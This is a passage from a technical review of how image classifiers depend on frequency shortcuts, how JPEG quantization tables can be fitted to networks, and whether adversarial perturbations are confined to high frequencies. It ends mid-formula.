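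The researchers then looked for something similar in ImageNet-10, a subset with ten classes. Zebra pictures have more energy at middle and high frequencies than pictures of the other classes, and hummingbird pictures have less at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned to tell both classes from the others early in training. The researchers therefore suspected that it was using frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that predict the label in the training data but stop predicting it when conditions change.

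Shunxin Wang and colleagues looked for the frequencies a network relies on by removing one at a time from the pictures of a class and recording how much the loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and tested the network on pictures that contained only those. It still recognised 80% of the zebras, compared with 96% in full pictures, and 54% of the container ships, but none of the wagons. When pictures of other classes were reduced to the zebra frequencies, the network mistook 12% of them for zebras. With the container ship frequencies, it mistook 19% for container ships. These mistakes suggest that the remaining pattern is enough to trigger the label.

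Other training methods and larger networks changed the shortcuts but did not eliminate them. A ResNet-50 recognised 16% of the filtered zebras but 70% of the filtered container ships. Training a ResNet-18 on pictures with replaced textures reduced its scores for both classes to 6%. But its score for filtered Siamese cats rose from 80% to 98%, and it misclassified 55% of the other filtered pictures as Siamese cats.

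Shunxin Wang and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts do harm by showing the networks paintings, toys and other renderings of related objects. The test counted "container ship" as the correct class for a fishing vessel and "zebra" as the correct class for a horse. The ResNet-18 classified 43% of the fishing vessels correctly but only 3% of the horses, and averaged 37% over all ten classes. The researchers attribute the result on horses to a shortcut based on stripes. This is weak evidence of harm, because a person would also refuse to label a horse a zebra.

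Removing frequencies one by one would take an estimated 8,500 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, used a faster method that took 220 hours. They tested random combinations of large blocks of the spectrum, kept the best ones for each class and searched within them using smaller and smaller blocks, until about 5% of the spectrum remained. On ImageNet-10, their method found strong shortcuts in six classes, compared with two for the older method.

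On the full ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers had shortcuts. The networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on new photographs and common corruptions, which largely preserve texture. They were less accurate on classes with shortcuts when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, and there was little difference on sketches. Some of these gaps may exist because the classes differ in difficulty.

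The strongest shortcut was for the class "window screen", where a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the full pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Part of this result may come from the method. Wang and colleagues count a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises enough of its filtered pictures, even if it also puts many pictures of other things in that class. A picture made of few frequencies tends to look like a regular mesh, so the network might label many filtered pictures "window screen" whatever they show.

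Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 found different sets of frequencies for aeroplanes, but all of them left similar stripes in the picture. A shortcut therefore seems to be a visual pattern that several sets of frequencies can produce, so a list of its exact frequencies means little.

### When the shortcut is a broad pattern

Shortcuts at low frequencies can do as much harm as those at high ones. In the texture tasks of Şirin and colleagues, removing a few of the lowest components raised ordinary accuracy by up to 10%. On ground surfaces, a ResNet-50 averaged 69.0% over six training settings with full pictures, 76.0% without the single lowest component and 76.8% without the lowest four. Most of this gain came from removing the lowest component, which holds only average brightness and tint. Şirin and colleagues regard the low components in these tasks as background features such as shading and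 camera effects.

They attribute the use of a worse clue to gradient starvation, a mechanism that Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021. Each training picture contributes a smaller gradient as the network becomes confident of the right label. If a few strong, broad components are enough to fit the training pictures, little gradient remains to strengthen the weights for fine patterns, which are harder to learn. Removing the broad components from the training pictures leaves more gradient for learning the fine patterns.

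Even the mildest fog lowered these networks' accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and removing the low-frequency components raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%. The networks probably improved both because they no longer depended on overall brightness and because the filter removed much of the fog, since Şirin and colleagues filtered the test pictures after adding it. Only part of the 40% gain therefore came from the networks learning better rules. Networks trained on full pictures lost little accuracy under blur, which hardly affects low frequencies, and the filter helped in some cases and hurt in others. Mild fog made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the useful components are spread more evenly over the lower half of the spectrum.

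Photographs with real background changes are a better test. Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on objects in four kinds of surroundings, such as grass or autumn scenery, and tested it on the same kinds of object in new surroundings. Removing low-frequency components raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another, which suggests that the network had partly learned the backgrounds.

### How much comes from the pictures?

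Changing the pictures can greatly shift the frequency band a network favours, while changing the network's design usually has a smaller effect. With hybrid pictures, for example, the same design was four times as accurate on fine detail. Shunxin Wang and colleagues found the important frequencies with a ResNet-18, then gave a vision transformer pictures that contained only those frequencies. It recognised 92% of the container ships and 82% of the Siamese cats, so two very different designs could use the same frequencies. In the texture study, removing low-frequency components raised accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations of four networks and three datasets.

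The two exceptions were vision transformers on the textile images, which show people wearing the fabrics. Removing just one component made a ResNet-50 spread its reliance over finer ones, while a small transformer kept relying on the lowest components that remained. Şirin and colleagues attribute this difference to the transformer's separate patches, which make fine detail harder to extract than a convolutional network's overlapping grids do.

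A network's earlier training on other pictures also matters. On the ground surfaces, removing low-frequency components raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, made little difference at first to its much larger successor, DINOv3, and sharply lowered CLIP's accuracy. Şirin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies. But they trained only a final layer on top of each model. CLIP's earlier layers could not adapt to the filtered pictures, so some of its drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input.

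This evidence suggests that the training pictures largely determine which frequency bands predict the label and which are strong enough for a network to learn early. Convolution also makes networks vulnerable to single-frequency perturbations, and network design and weight decay affect how strongly a network favours some bands. If so, a JPEG quantization table fitted to a classifier should transfer more easily between networks trained on the same pictures than between different kinds of pictures.

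## How much can JPEG discard before a classifier fails, and which components does it need?

Before fitting a new quantization table to a classifier, we need to know how much accuracy the classifier loses with the standard table. The loss depends on whether the classifier was trained on compressed images. If we compress only the test images, the loss reflects both how much the classifier relies on the discarded information and the errors that unfamiliar artefacts cause. If we also compress the training images, we measure whether the remaining information is enough to classify the images.

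### Compression at test time only

ImageNet networks lose little accuracy under moderate compression and much more near the bottom of the quality scale. Amer, Shaterian and Yang (2023), in *Deep Selector-JPEG*, compressed all 50,000 validation pictures and ran existing networks on them. When the files shrank 3.5-fold, top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) stayed close to its original level. At quality 10, the files shrank 11-fold and accuracy fell by about 8 to 10 points. These ratios are relative to the ImageNet files, which are themselves JPEGs. Relative to raw pixels, Li and colleagues measured a ratio of about 22 to 1 already at quality 50.

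JPEG at quality 10 damages smooth shading as well as fine detail. The quantization step for the DC coefficient is 80. That coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness, so the average can change only in jumps of 10 grey levels, and a softly shaded sky breaks into visible blocks. The steps for the lowest-frequency AC coefficients are 50 to 70, which also removes gentle shading within a block.

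How much a network suffers depends strongly on its training, even if JPEG artefacts played no part in that training. Yin and colleagues tested differently trained networks on common corruptions, one of which is JPEG compression. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures and on JPEG-compressed ones, averaged over five strengths of compression:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, JPEG | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, JPEG |
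| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 96.3% | 80.1% | 76.2% | 66.3% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 85.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Behind a low-pass filter | 92.4% | 84.1% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| Behind a "high-pass" filter | 93.8% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 63.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the normal network lost 16 points of accuracy under JPEG compression, while the one trained with Gaussian noise lost only 3. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides the weak fine patterns first. A network trained on noisy images has to classify them without those patterns, so it can also do so when JPEG removes them. Training on a wide range of corruptions other than JPEG helped less, and networks trained on all the other usable corruptions in the benchmark still lost 7 points.

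The CIFAR-10 network behind the "high-pass" filter lost the most accuracy, falling from 94% to 64%. Despite its name, this filter lets most low frequencies through, but the network still seems to have depended more on fine detail than the normal one. It was 8 points worse on pictures with Gaussian blur and only 2 points worse on pictures with fog.

In the low-pass row for ImageNet, the network lost 14 points, 4 more than the normal network. It received only frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction. If JPEG were simply a low-pass filter, it should hardly have affected this network, because the network's own filter had already removed the fine detail. JPEG's division of the picture into blocks explains at least part of the loss. A 224-pixel picture has 28 blocks per row, so rounding errors in the block averages form patterns of up to 14 cycles per image, which pass through the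 filter. The network also has no detail above 22 cycles to use instead.

### Training on compressed pictures

Networks that train on compressed pictures can do without most of the file. Nayak and Friedland, in *Deep Layers Beware*, an Amazon study, made ten versions of each of several image collections, from uncompressed down to a tenth of the original size. They fine-tuned a network on each version, meaning that they continued the training of a network that had already learned from other pictures. On the collections of larger pictures, accuracy hardly changed until the files had shrunk to about 30% of their size. These are the results of a second experiment at that setting, with EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network:

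| Collection | Storage, compared with original | Accuracy, original files | Accuracy, compressed files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTD (textures) | 22% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 14% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 33% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 22% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34% | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 83% | 64% |

Compression did not reduce accuracy even on the texture collection, where fine detail is supposed to matter. The textures in these photographs are evidently coarse or strong enough to survive it.

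Nayak and Friedland suggest that compression harms CIFAR pictures because they are too small to contain superfluous detail. JPEG's block size supports this explanation. A block covers a quarter of the width of a CIFAR picture, so the coefficients that JPEG rounds coarsely describe larger parts of the object. But file headers also bias the comparison against CIFAR. The 60,000 compressed CIFAR-10 pictures take up 44.3 megabytes, or about 740 bytes each. An ordinary JPEG file uses roughly 600 bytes for quantization tables, code tables and other headers, which would leave under 150 bytes for the picture itself. At the same relative file size, CIFAR pictures were probably rounded much more coarsely than the others.

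The study also looked for other benefits of compression and found none. Networks trained on compressed pictures did not reach their final accuracy in fewer epochs. The study also did not find that compression lets a smaller network match a larger one, but this test was weak. It trained networks of five sizes for ten epochs each, which was probably too few for the largest, since it did worse than the smallest on most collections (52.9% against 65.2% on the textures).

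In the last of these tests, noise in the training pictures lowered accuracy from 96% to 79%, and compressing the noisy pictures lowered it further, to 76%. The rounding rule predicts that compression would not remove noise this strong. Nayak and Friedland added to each pixel a random amount with a standard deviation equal to the pixel's own brightness, which is 128 grey levels for a mid-grey pixel. The DCT preserves energy, so noise of this strength also adds a random amount of about 128 to every coefficient. JPEG rounds a coefficient to zero only if it is smaller than half a step, and the largest luminance step at quality 50 is 121, so JPEG removes weak noise but keeps much of the noise in this test.

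Easy tasks tolerate compression better. In *CNNs for JPEGs*, dos Santos, Sebe and Almeida (2023) sorted part of ImageNet into 12 broad categories, such as dog, bottle and vehicle. A ResNet-50 classified these with 96.5% accuracy at quality 100 and 95.8% at quality 25. They seem to have re-encoded the whole collection, so the network had probably trained on images of the same quality. However, heavy compression still lowers accuracy even when networks train on compressed images. Qi and colleagues trained a separate network at each of several quality settings, and accuracy rose with quality on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

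### How to fit a quantization table to a network

Suppose that a squared error of e in one DCT coefficient raises a network's loss by s · e, where s is the network's sensitivity to that coefficient. If the step Q is small compared with the coefficient's typical strength σ, the rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Q/2 and Q/2. Its mean square is Q²/12, so the rounding costs

s · Q²/12

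Doubling the step Q saves about one bit each time the encoder stores the coefficient. In the best table, saving one more bit does the same harm at every coefficient. Otherwise, moving bits between coefficients would reduce the total harm. This requires s · Q² to be the same for every coefficient, so Q should be proportional to 1/√s.

The rule no longer holds once the step is more than about four times σ. The coefficient then almost always becomes 0, and the harm stays close to s · σ² however large the step. This matters for fine patterns because their σ is small. If a network is four times as sensitive to a fine pattern as to a broad one, but the fine pattern has a hundredth of the power, deleting the fine pattern does 1/25 as much harm as deleting the broad one. A good table for a network can therefore discard patterns the network is highly sensitive to.

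*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (Salamah, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that measure a trained network's sensitivity and choose smaller quantization steps where the network is more sensitive. DeepN-JPEG (Zihao Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early quantization table designed for networks, divides the 64 coefficients into frequency bands and derives the steps from a few shared parameters. Li and colleagues object that its designers tuned and tested it on the same dataset, ImageNet, and that it recompresses images that are already JPEGs.

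DeepN-JPEG's gain over ordinary JPEG may also have been small. Amer and colleagues kept the standard table, chose a quality factor for each picture, and got a similar result, with nearly the original accuracy at 3.5 to 1 compression. At that ratio, their method was only about 0.2 points more accurate than ordinary JPEG.

### What the searches found

Li and colleagues tested 4,000 random quantization tables on a fixed ResNet-50, using pictures they had shrunk from large originals. For each table, they drew 64 random numbers, sorted them, and filled the table in zig-zag order, so that the steps grew from low frequency to high. At the same file size, the best tables gave 1 to 2 points higher accuracy than the standard one over most of the quality range. At the same accuracy, they compressed 10% to 200% better.

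Some of this advantage was luck, because the search used only 2,500 pictures and the best of thousands of tables tends to look better than it is. The advantage was smaller on other pictures. At the file size of quality 50, the chosen table still beat the standard one by 1.2 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. More elaborate search methods did slightly better during the search, with gains of up to 2.5 points over the standard table, but on new pictures their tables were no better than those made from sorted random numbers.

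In the search, none of the 1,000 unsorted random tables beat the standard one. With sorting, 52 tables gave almost the same compression as the standard table at quality 50, and 45 of them beat it. So this network, like a human viewer, needs broad patterns more precisely than fine ones. Beyond that ordering, the measured human thresholds behind the standard table gave the network no advantage over random numbers.

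Luo and colleagues replaced the random search with gradient descent. Their loss adds up three terms with adjustable weights:

loss = c₁ · file size + c₂ · squared pixel error + c₃ · classification loss

For classification, they set c₂ to zero and trained one luminance table and one chrominance table on the ImageNet training pictures. Accuracy at a given file size rose by up to 0.7 points, with a larger gain for MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, than for the ResNets. Tables fitted to MobileNetV3 also improved the accuracy of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 over a wide range of file sizes. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so this is consistent with the idea that the training pictures largely determine which components a network needs. The result doesn't show how well such tables would work on tissue slides or satellite images.

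A quantization table can also improve when it no longer allows for human vision. Luo and colleagues set c₃ to zero and obtained a table that minimises pixel error and ignores classification. Its luminance steps range from about 14 to 26, compared with 10 to 121 in the standard table, and it makes files up to 25% smaller at the same pixel error. Li and colleagues found that accuracy follows pixel error closely, though not perfectly. Part of the gain from "network-oriented" tables may therefore come from dropping the allowance for human vision rather than from tuning the table to a network.

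All these tables served networks that had trained on pictures compressed with standard tables, which puts a new table at a disadvantage. Qi and colleagues trained the table and the classifier together. Their model stores the reciprocal of each step, q = 1/Q, so it can discard a component completely by setting q to 0, and a penalty on large q keeps the files small. They compared the result with networks that had trained on standard JPEGs:

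- On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by up to 2.4 points at 0.75 to 1.5 kilobytes per picture.
- On Tiny ImageNet, it rose by up to 4 points at 0.9 to 1.6 kilobytes.
- On ImageNet, top-5 accuracy rose by up to 3.7 points below 11 kilobytes, with hardly any difference above that.

These are the largest gains from any of the tables, probably because the network could adapt. Some of the saving may come from the entropy coder, whose codes Qi and colleagues also fitted to the new tables. At larger file sizes the new tables offer no gain, because the standard table already keeps almost everything the network can use.

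The learned tables still favoured low frequencies and dropped some of the high ones. The penalty on q encourages this, so a dropped component may help the classifier, but too little to offset the penalty for keeping it.

### Can compression make a classifier more accurate?

Compression occasionally corrects a classifier's mistake. Amer and colleagues found that the network Inception V3 ranked the correct label for one ImageNet picture second at the original quality and at qualities 60 and 40, but first at quality 10. Salamah and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Yang, Amer and Jiang that generalized such cases into a principle, "compression helps". Accuracy rises considerably if someone who knows the correct label picks the best quality for each picture. The proposed explanation is that compression removes noise and distracting background.

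That conclusion does not follow from the experiment, because using the correct label to choose among versions of a picture raises accuracy even if compression itself doesn't help. Suppose a network scores two labels equally, one of them correct, and each version of the picture tips it toward one or the other at random. It is right half the time with one version, but with two versions, at least one gives the right answer 75% of the time. The same objection applies to the tables that Luo and colleagues fitted to single pictures by gradient descent on the correct label. These tables greatly increased accuracy, but they present that increase only as an upper limit.

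A fair version has to choose each image's quality factor without using its correct label. Amer and colleagues trained small networks to predict, for each quality factor, whether the correct label would rank at least as high after compression as before. Their system then uses the lowest quality factor for which the networks predict this. Across ten classifiers, accuracy was 0.2 to 1 percentage points higher than with ordinary JPEG at the same total file size, with the largest gain at a compression ratio of about 10 to 1. The system saves space by compressing easy images more, which doesn't mean the classifier is more accurate than it was on the originals.

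Salamah and colleagues tried for exactly that. They placed a JPEG-like layer in front of a network and trained its 128 step sizes together with the network's weights, with no concern for file size. Real rounding has no useful gradient, so the layer replaces a coefficient z with a weighted average of the allowed values, the multiples of Q:

output = Σᵢ wᵢ · iQ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−α(z − iQ)²)

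The constant α controls the softness. These are some of the results:

| Collection | Network | Without the layer | With the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG13 | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | ResNet-18 | 54.0% | 58.8% |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Flowers | DenseNet-121 | 51.3% | 72.2% |

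The gains on birds and flowers are averages over three runs and far larger than the variation between runs, so they are real. It's less clear that compression caused them. With αQ² = 5, a coefficient of 0.3 steps comes out as 0.12 steps, while true rounding would make it 0. The output always rises with the input, so two different coefficients never give the same output, and in principle the layer loses no information. It pushes weak coefficients towards zero, but the network can still use them. Salamah and colleagues note that the layer can be seen as a trainable activation function. The datasets with the largest gains have few training images per class, and a change that makes overfitting harder can help a great deal on such datasets.

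On ImageNet, the layer may have left images practically unchanged. Salamah and colleagues kept αQ² at 0.7 there, and at that setting the formula turns a value of 0.3 quantization steps into 0.300, where ordinary rounding would give 0. The paper reports no repeated runs, so if the layer used this setting when it processed images, the improvements of 0.2 to 0.4 points could be ordinary variation in training.

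### Networks that read DCT coefficients

A JPEG decoder recovers the DCT coefficients first and computes pixels from them afterwards. A network can take the coefficients directly and save the second step. For a 224-pixel picture the input is then a stack of 192 small maps, 64 for luminance and 64 for each chrominance channel. Each map has 28 × 28 positions, one per block, and shows how strong one cosine pattern is across the picture. (The chrominance maps start out smaller if the file has reduced colour resolution, and some designs enlarge them to match.)

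Gueguen and colleagues built several such versions of ResNet-50 in 2018. According to figures collected by dos Santos and colleagues, they reached 75.9% to 76.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the same network on pixels. When dos Santos and colleagues trained two of the designs themselves, both did slightly worse than the pixel version. We would expect roughly equal accuracy because the DCT is reversible, so the coefficients contain the same information as the decoded pixels. Deguerre and colleagues trained a version on luminance alone, which removed two thirds of the maps, and it reached 73.3%, compared with 74.8% for one with colour.

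This arrangement makes it easy to drop components. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Frequency Domain*, let the network learn which of the 192 maps to drop. A small gate module averages each map to a single number, computes from these numbers the probability that each map is useful, and switches the maps on or off at random with those probabilities. The training loss is

loss = classification loss + λ · (number of maps switched on)

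so every map has the same price, and the network keeps a map only if it lowers the classification loss by more than λ. On/off decisions have no gradient, so training uses a standard smooth approximation to them.

The gates usually kept low-frequency maps and dropped high-frequency ones, and they kept luminance more often than chrominance. In the chrominance channels, however, they kept the maps with zig-zag numbers 6 and 9 more often than numbers 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues rescaled every map to the same mean and variance before it reached the network's main layers, so the greater strength of low frequencies does not fully explain the preference for them. The researchers conclude that networks resemble human vision in this respect and that JPEG may suit both. The random tables of Li and colleagues also support this order of importance, but not the exact step sizes.

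With a fixed selection of maps, a ResNet-50 could keep only 24 of 192, dropping 87.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy. This 24-map network was 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network on pixels, with half as many input numbers. But its pictures were 448 × 448 pixels before the DCT, while the ordinary network's were 224 × 224, so it had access to finer detail. The picture size also changes what "low frequency" means. The cosine pattern with u = 3 corresponds to 42 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture but about 84 in a 448-pixel one, which a study of 224-pixel pictures might well count as high.

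### Which coefficients are enough?

Using their 12-category task, dos Santos and colleagues compared different parts of the DCT spectrum directly. They trained a network on 32 of the 64 coefficients in each colour channel, numbered in zig-zag order:

| Coefficients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest (1–32) | 94.5% |
| Both ends (1–16 and 49–64) | 94.1% |
| Middle (17–48) | 93.3% |
| Highest (33–64) | 90.7% |
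| All 64 | 94.2% |

They take this as confirmation that high frequencies matter little. The lowest-frequency half does work as well as the whole, but the highest-frequency half alone is less than 4 points behind, even though it lacks everything a viewer would use first. Both halves must contain much of the same evidence.

The block structure helps to explain this. A high coefficient measures a fine pattern within one 8 × 8 block, and a map of its values across all blocks shows where in the picture that pattern is strong. A dog's fur produces large values and the wall behind it small ones, so the dog's outline appears in the map. A Fourier high-pass filter on the whole picture leaves similar traces, which a network can detect by measuring how strong the fine patterns are in each area. A network trained only on high coefficients therefore loses smooth shading and colour but keeps the layout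 of the scene.

More difficult tasks need more coefficients. This is the accuracy of the same kind of network with all the coefficients in each colour channel and with only the lowest ones:

| Coefficients per channel | 12 categories | 211 categories | 1,000 categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 94.2% | 70.3% | 72.3% |
| Lowest 32 | 94.5% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Lowest 16 | 93.9% | 68.1% | 67.0% |

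Keeping a quarter of the coefficients lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with 12 categories, 2.2 with 211 and 5.3 with all 1,000. The first two tasks use the same pictures, sorted into coarse or fine categories. A network can recognise a dog without some of the detail it would need to name the breed.

The network with fewer inputs was also smaller, so the missing coefficients explain only part of the 5.3-point drop. In the same study, three networks of nearly the same reduced size received all 192 maps, learned how to combine them, and reached 69.6% to 70.0%. Judging by these networks, the smaller size accounts for about 2.5 points of the drop and the missing coefficients for a little under 3.

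*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) limits the frequencies in a network's filters rather than in its images. It rewrites each learned 3 × 3 kernel as a sum of nine cosine patterns, keeps only the three lowest-frequency ones and retrains those. VGG16 and ResNet-50 still reached more than 92% of their normal ImageNet accuracy. The three patterns are an average and two differences between opposite sides of the grid. A filter that subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right responds most to waves four pixels long, which is 56 cycles across a map 224 pixels wide. These filters can therefore still pick up fairly fine detail, so the result does not show that broad patterns in the image are enough.

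### What surviving accuracy can and cannot show

If a network trained and tested on compressed pictures loses no accuracy, the task doesn't require the discarded detail. A network trained on full pictures may still depend on that detail. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with noise reached 91% accuracy on JPEG-compressed pictures, while the normal network reached only 80%. The compressed pictures therefore contained enough information for 91% accuracy, so at least 11 points of the normal network's accuracy loss came from what it had learned to use.

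Detail that a network doesn't need can still be informative. In the texture tasks of Şirin and colleagues, removing middle or high frequencies from both the training and test pictures hardly changed accuracy, but removing the lowest components improved it. The fine detail was therefore the better evidence, even though the networks were about as accurate without it when the low frequencies were present.

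File size is a poor measure of the information a classifier uses. Nayak and Friedland describe a file at 30% of its original size as having lost 70% of its information content, but a file's size measures how many bits the encoder needs to describe the pixels, and most of those bits have no bearing on the label. The grain on a wall takes many bits to store but doesn't help identify the dog in front of it. A file can also grow without gaining information. The ImageNet subset used by dos Santos and colleagues already had reduced colour resolution, and re-encoding it at full colour resolution raised its size from 20.3 to 31.3 gigabytes without restoring the missing colour detail.

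The images in these experiments have also usually been compressed already, so most of the experiments can't show the value of anything the first compression removed. *How Far Can We Get with Neural Networks Straight from JPEG?* (dos Santos, Sebe and Almeida, 2020) points out that most benchmark collections contain JPEGs of higher quality than people commonly use. The first compression therefore probably removed little that matters. The standard ImageNet-C files were compressed again after the corruption, which is why Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions afresh in memory.

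Li and colleagues came closest to testing uncompressed pictures by using shrunken originals, but the ResNet-50 they tested was trained on ordinary ImageNet files, which are JPEGs. If uncompressed photographs contain fine detail that would help distinguish the classes, the network could not have learned to use it from those files.

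## Are adversarial perturbations confined to high frequencies?

Some adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, but attackers can also build them from broad patterns, and these fool classifiers too. Many researchers used to think that perturbations consisted only of the fine detail that JPEG discards. If that were true, compressing every picture before classification would be an effective defence that needs little computation, because moderate JPEG compression lowers a classifier's accuracy only slightly.

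### Where the belief came from

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) explains how the belief that adversarial perturbations are confined to high frequencies arose. People see fine patterns poorly and don't notice the perturbations, so researchers made the plausible guess that the perturbations were fine patterns. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because blurring or JPEG-compressing the attacked images appeared to work as a defence. But most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and the same defences are much less convincing on larger images.

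Maiya and colleagues also object that the experiments lack a control. To show that high frequencies are special, a researcher would have to remove the low frequencies from attacked pictures as well and find that this does not restore accuracy. But removing low frequencies destroys much of what the network needs to recognise the picture, so accuracy falls whichever frequencies the perturbation was in.

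Haohan Wang and colleagues' work on high-frequency components gave a theoretical basis for the belief that adversarial perturbations are confined to high frequencies. According to the summary in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), networks use fine patterns that people can't see, so an attacker can change those patterns without anyone noticing. This explains why high-frequency attacks are possible, but it does not rule out attacks at other frequencies.

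### Reading an average spectrum

The usual test has four steps:

1. Run an attack such as PGD on every test picture.
2. Keep the perturbations that caused an error.
3. Compute the Fourier transform of each one.
4. Average the amplitudes at each frequency.

Yin and colleagues measured the average amplitude of adversarial perturbations at each frequency for two CIFAR-10 networks. For the normally trained network, it was about the same at all frequencies. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

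A perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across frequency components can still be mostly high-frequency compared with a photograph. Only about 20% of the components of a 32×32-pixel image lie within 8 cycles per image, so such a perturbation has about 80% of its energy above that limit. A photograph with an exact 1/f² power spectrum has only about 24% of its energy above it, excluding average brightness.

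PGD itself also adds fine detail. With a per-pixel limit on the perturbation, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, and taking the sign turns smooth waves into square ones. A square wave with 3 cycles per image has 81% of its energy at 3 cycles, 9% at 9 cycles and the rest at higher frequencies.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, measured how similar each frequency band of a picture was before and after an attack. They split each picture into a low and a high band, then split every band twice more to get eight. After one split, the high band had changed more, which fits the common belief that perturbations are mostly high-frequency. After three, the second-lowest of the eight bands was one of the two that had changed most, and the highest band came third. The answer therefore depends on how finely the researcher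 divides the spectrum.

### Why a spectrum does not limit other attacks

An average spectrum describes only the perturbations that one attack finds for one network. Yin and colleagues warn that these statistics always depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, and that overlooking this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks.

A short calculation shows how little an average spectrum rules out. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss. If the budget limits the sum of the squared changes, the best perturbation has the same shape as g, and therefore the same spectrum. An attacker who uses only one band has to make do with that band's part of the gradient. If the band holds a share s of the gradient's power, the loss rises by

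√s × the rise from the unrestricted attack

A frequency band with only 10% of the power gives 32% of the effect, and roughly tripling the amplitude makes up the difference. A band can therefore have very little power in the average spectrum and still be enough for an attack.

Yin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their Fourier heat maps, which show that a normally trained network is sensitive to all but the very lowest frequencies. An attacker who searches only low frequencies should therefore find errors easily. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports this with a filtering experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Perturbations still did considerable damage whether a low-pass filter removed their high frequencies or a high-pass filter removed their low ones.

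### Restricting an attack to one band

A more direct test is to force the attack to use a particular band. The attacker takes the DCT of the whole perturbation, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero with a mask of ones and zeros, and transforms the result back:

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT(mask × DCT(δ))

The attack then adds FreqMask(δ) to the picture instead of δ and computes its gradient through the mask, so it optimizes the perturbation within the band. Filtering an ordinary perturbation afterwards is a weaker test, because that perturbation was not optimized for the band. In a DCT of the whole picture, the cosine with index j completes j/2 cycles across the picture, so keeping the lowest 28 × 28 coefficients keeps frequencies up to about 14 cycles per image in each direction.

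A perturbation can be restricted exactly to a frequency band only under some budgets. Maiya and colleagues point out that it stays inside its band when the budget limits its sum of squares, but that the sign step used for a per-pixel budget spreads some energy into higher frequencies.

### Fewer queries with broad patterns

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, first restricted perturbations to low frequencies to save time. An attacker without access to a network's weights can only submit images and look at the outputs, and finding a successful perturbation this way often takes tens of thousands of queries. Guo and colleagues suspected that successful perturbations are more common among low-frequency patterns, so a random search limited to those patterns would succeed sooner.

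To check that the restriction did not rule out good perturbations, they first ran a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Highest frequency allowed (cycles per image, each direction) | Share of components | Success | Typical change per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 (no restriction) | 100% | 100% | 1.3 grey levels |
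| 14 | 1.6% | 100% | 2.1 grey levels |
| 7 | 0.4% | 95.5% | 3.2 grey levels |
| 3.5 | 0.1% | 56.0% | 3.2 grey levels |

With 1/64 of the components, the attack still always succeeded, and its perturbations were only 1.6 times as strong. By the √s rule, these components would hold about 40% of the gradient's power (1/1.6² ≈ 0.4). This is a rough estimate, since the rule assumes small changes and a single step, but it is far above the 1.6% (1/64) they would hold if the gradient were spread evenly.

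Guo and colleagues then modified two query-based attacks. The boundary attack starts from a noise picture that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave it misclassified. Drawing the steps from low frequencies reduced the median number of queries needed for success from 4,020 to 1,128, where success meant a typical change of at most 8 grey levels per pixel. The best cut-off differed between pictures, so the attack tried four, from 3.5 to 28 cycles, and dropped the least successful ones as it ran.

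The other attack, which uses natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient from the network's scores on many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Its task was harder because it had to make the network give one particular wrong label. Restricting the noise to the lower half of the frequency range in each direction reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444. The modified boundary attack also worked against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, whose top label for a dog photograph changed from "dog breed" to "close-up".

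A smaller search space is not enough to explain these savings. Suppose that a band contains m of the n components and a share s of the gradient's power. A random perturbation from this band then typically has

√(s × n/m)

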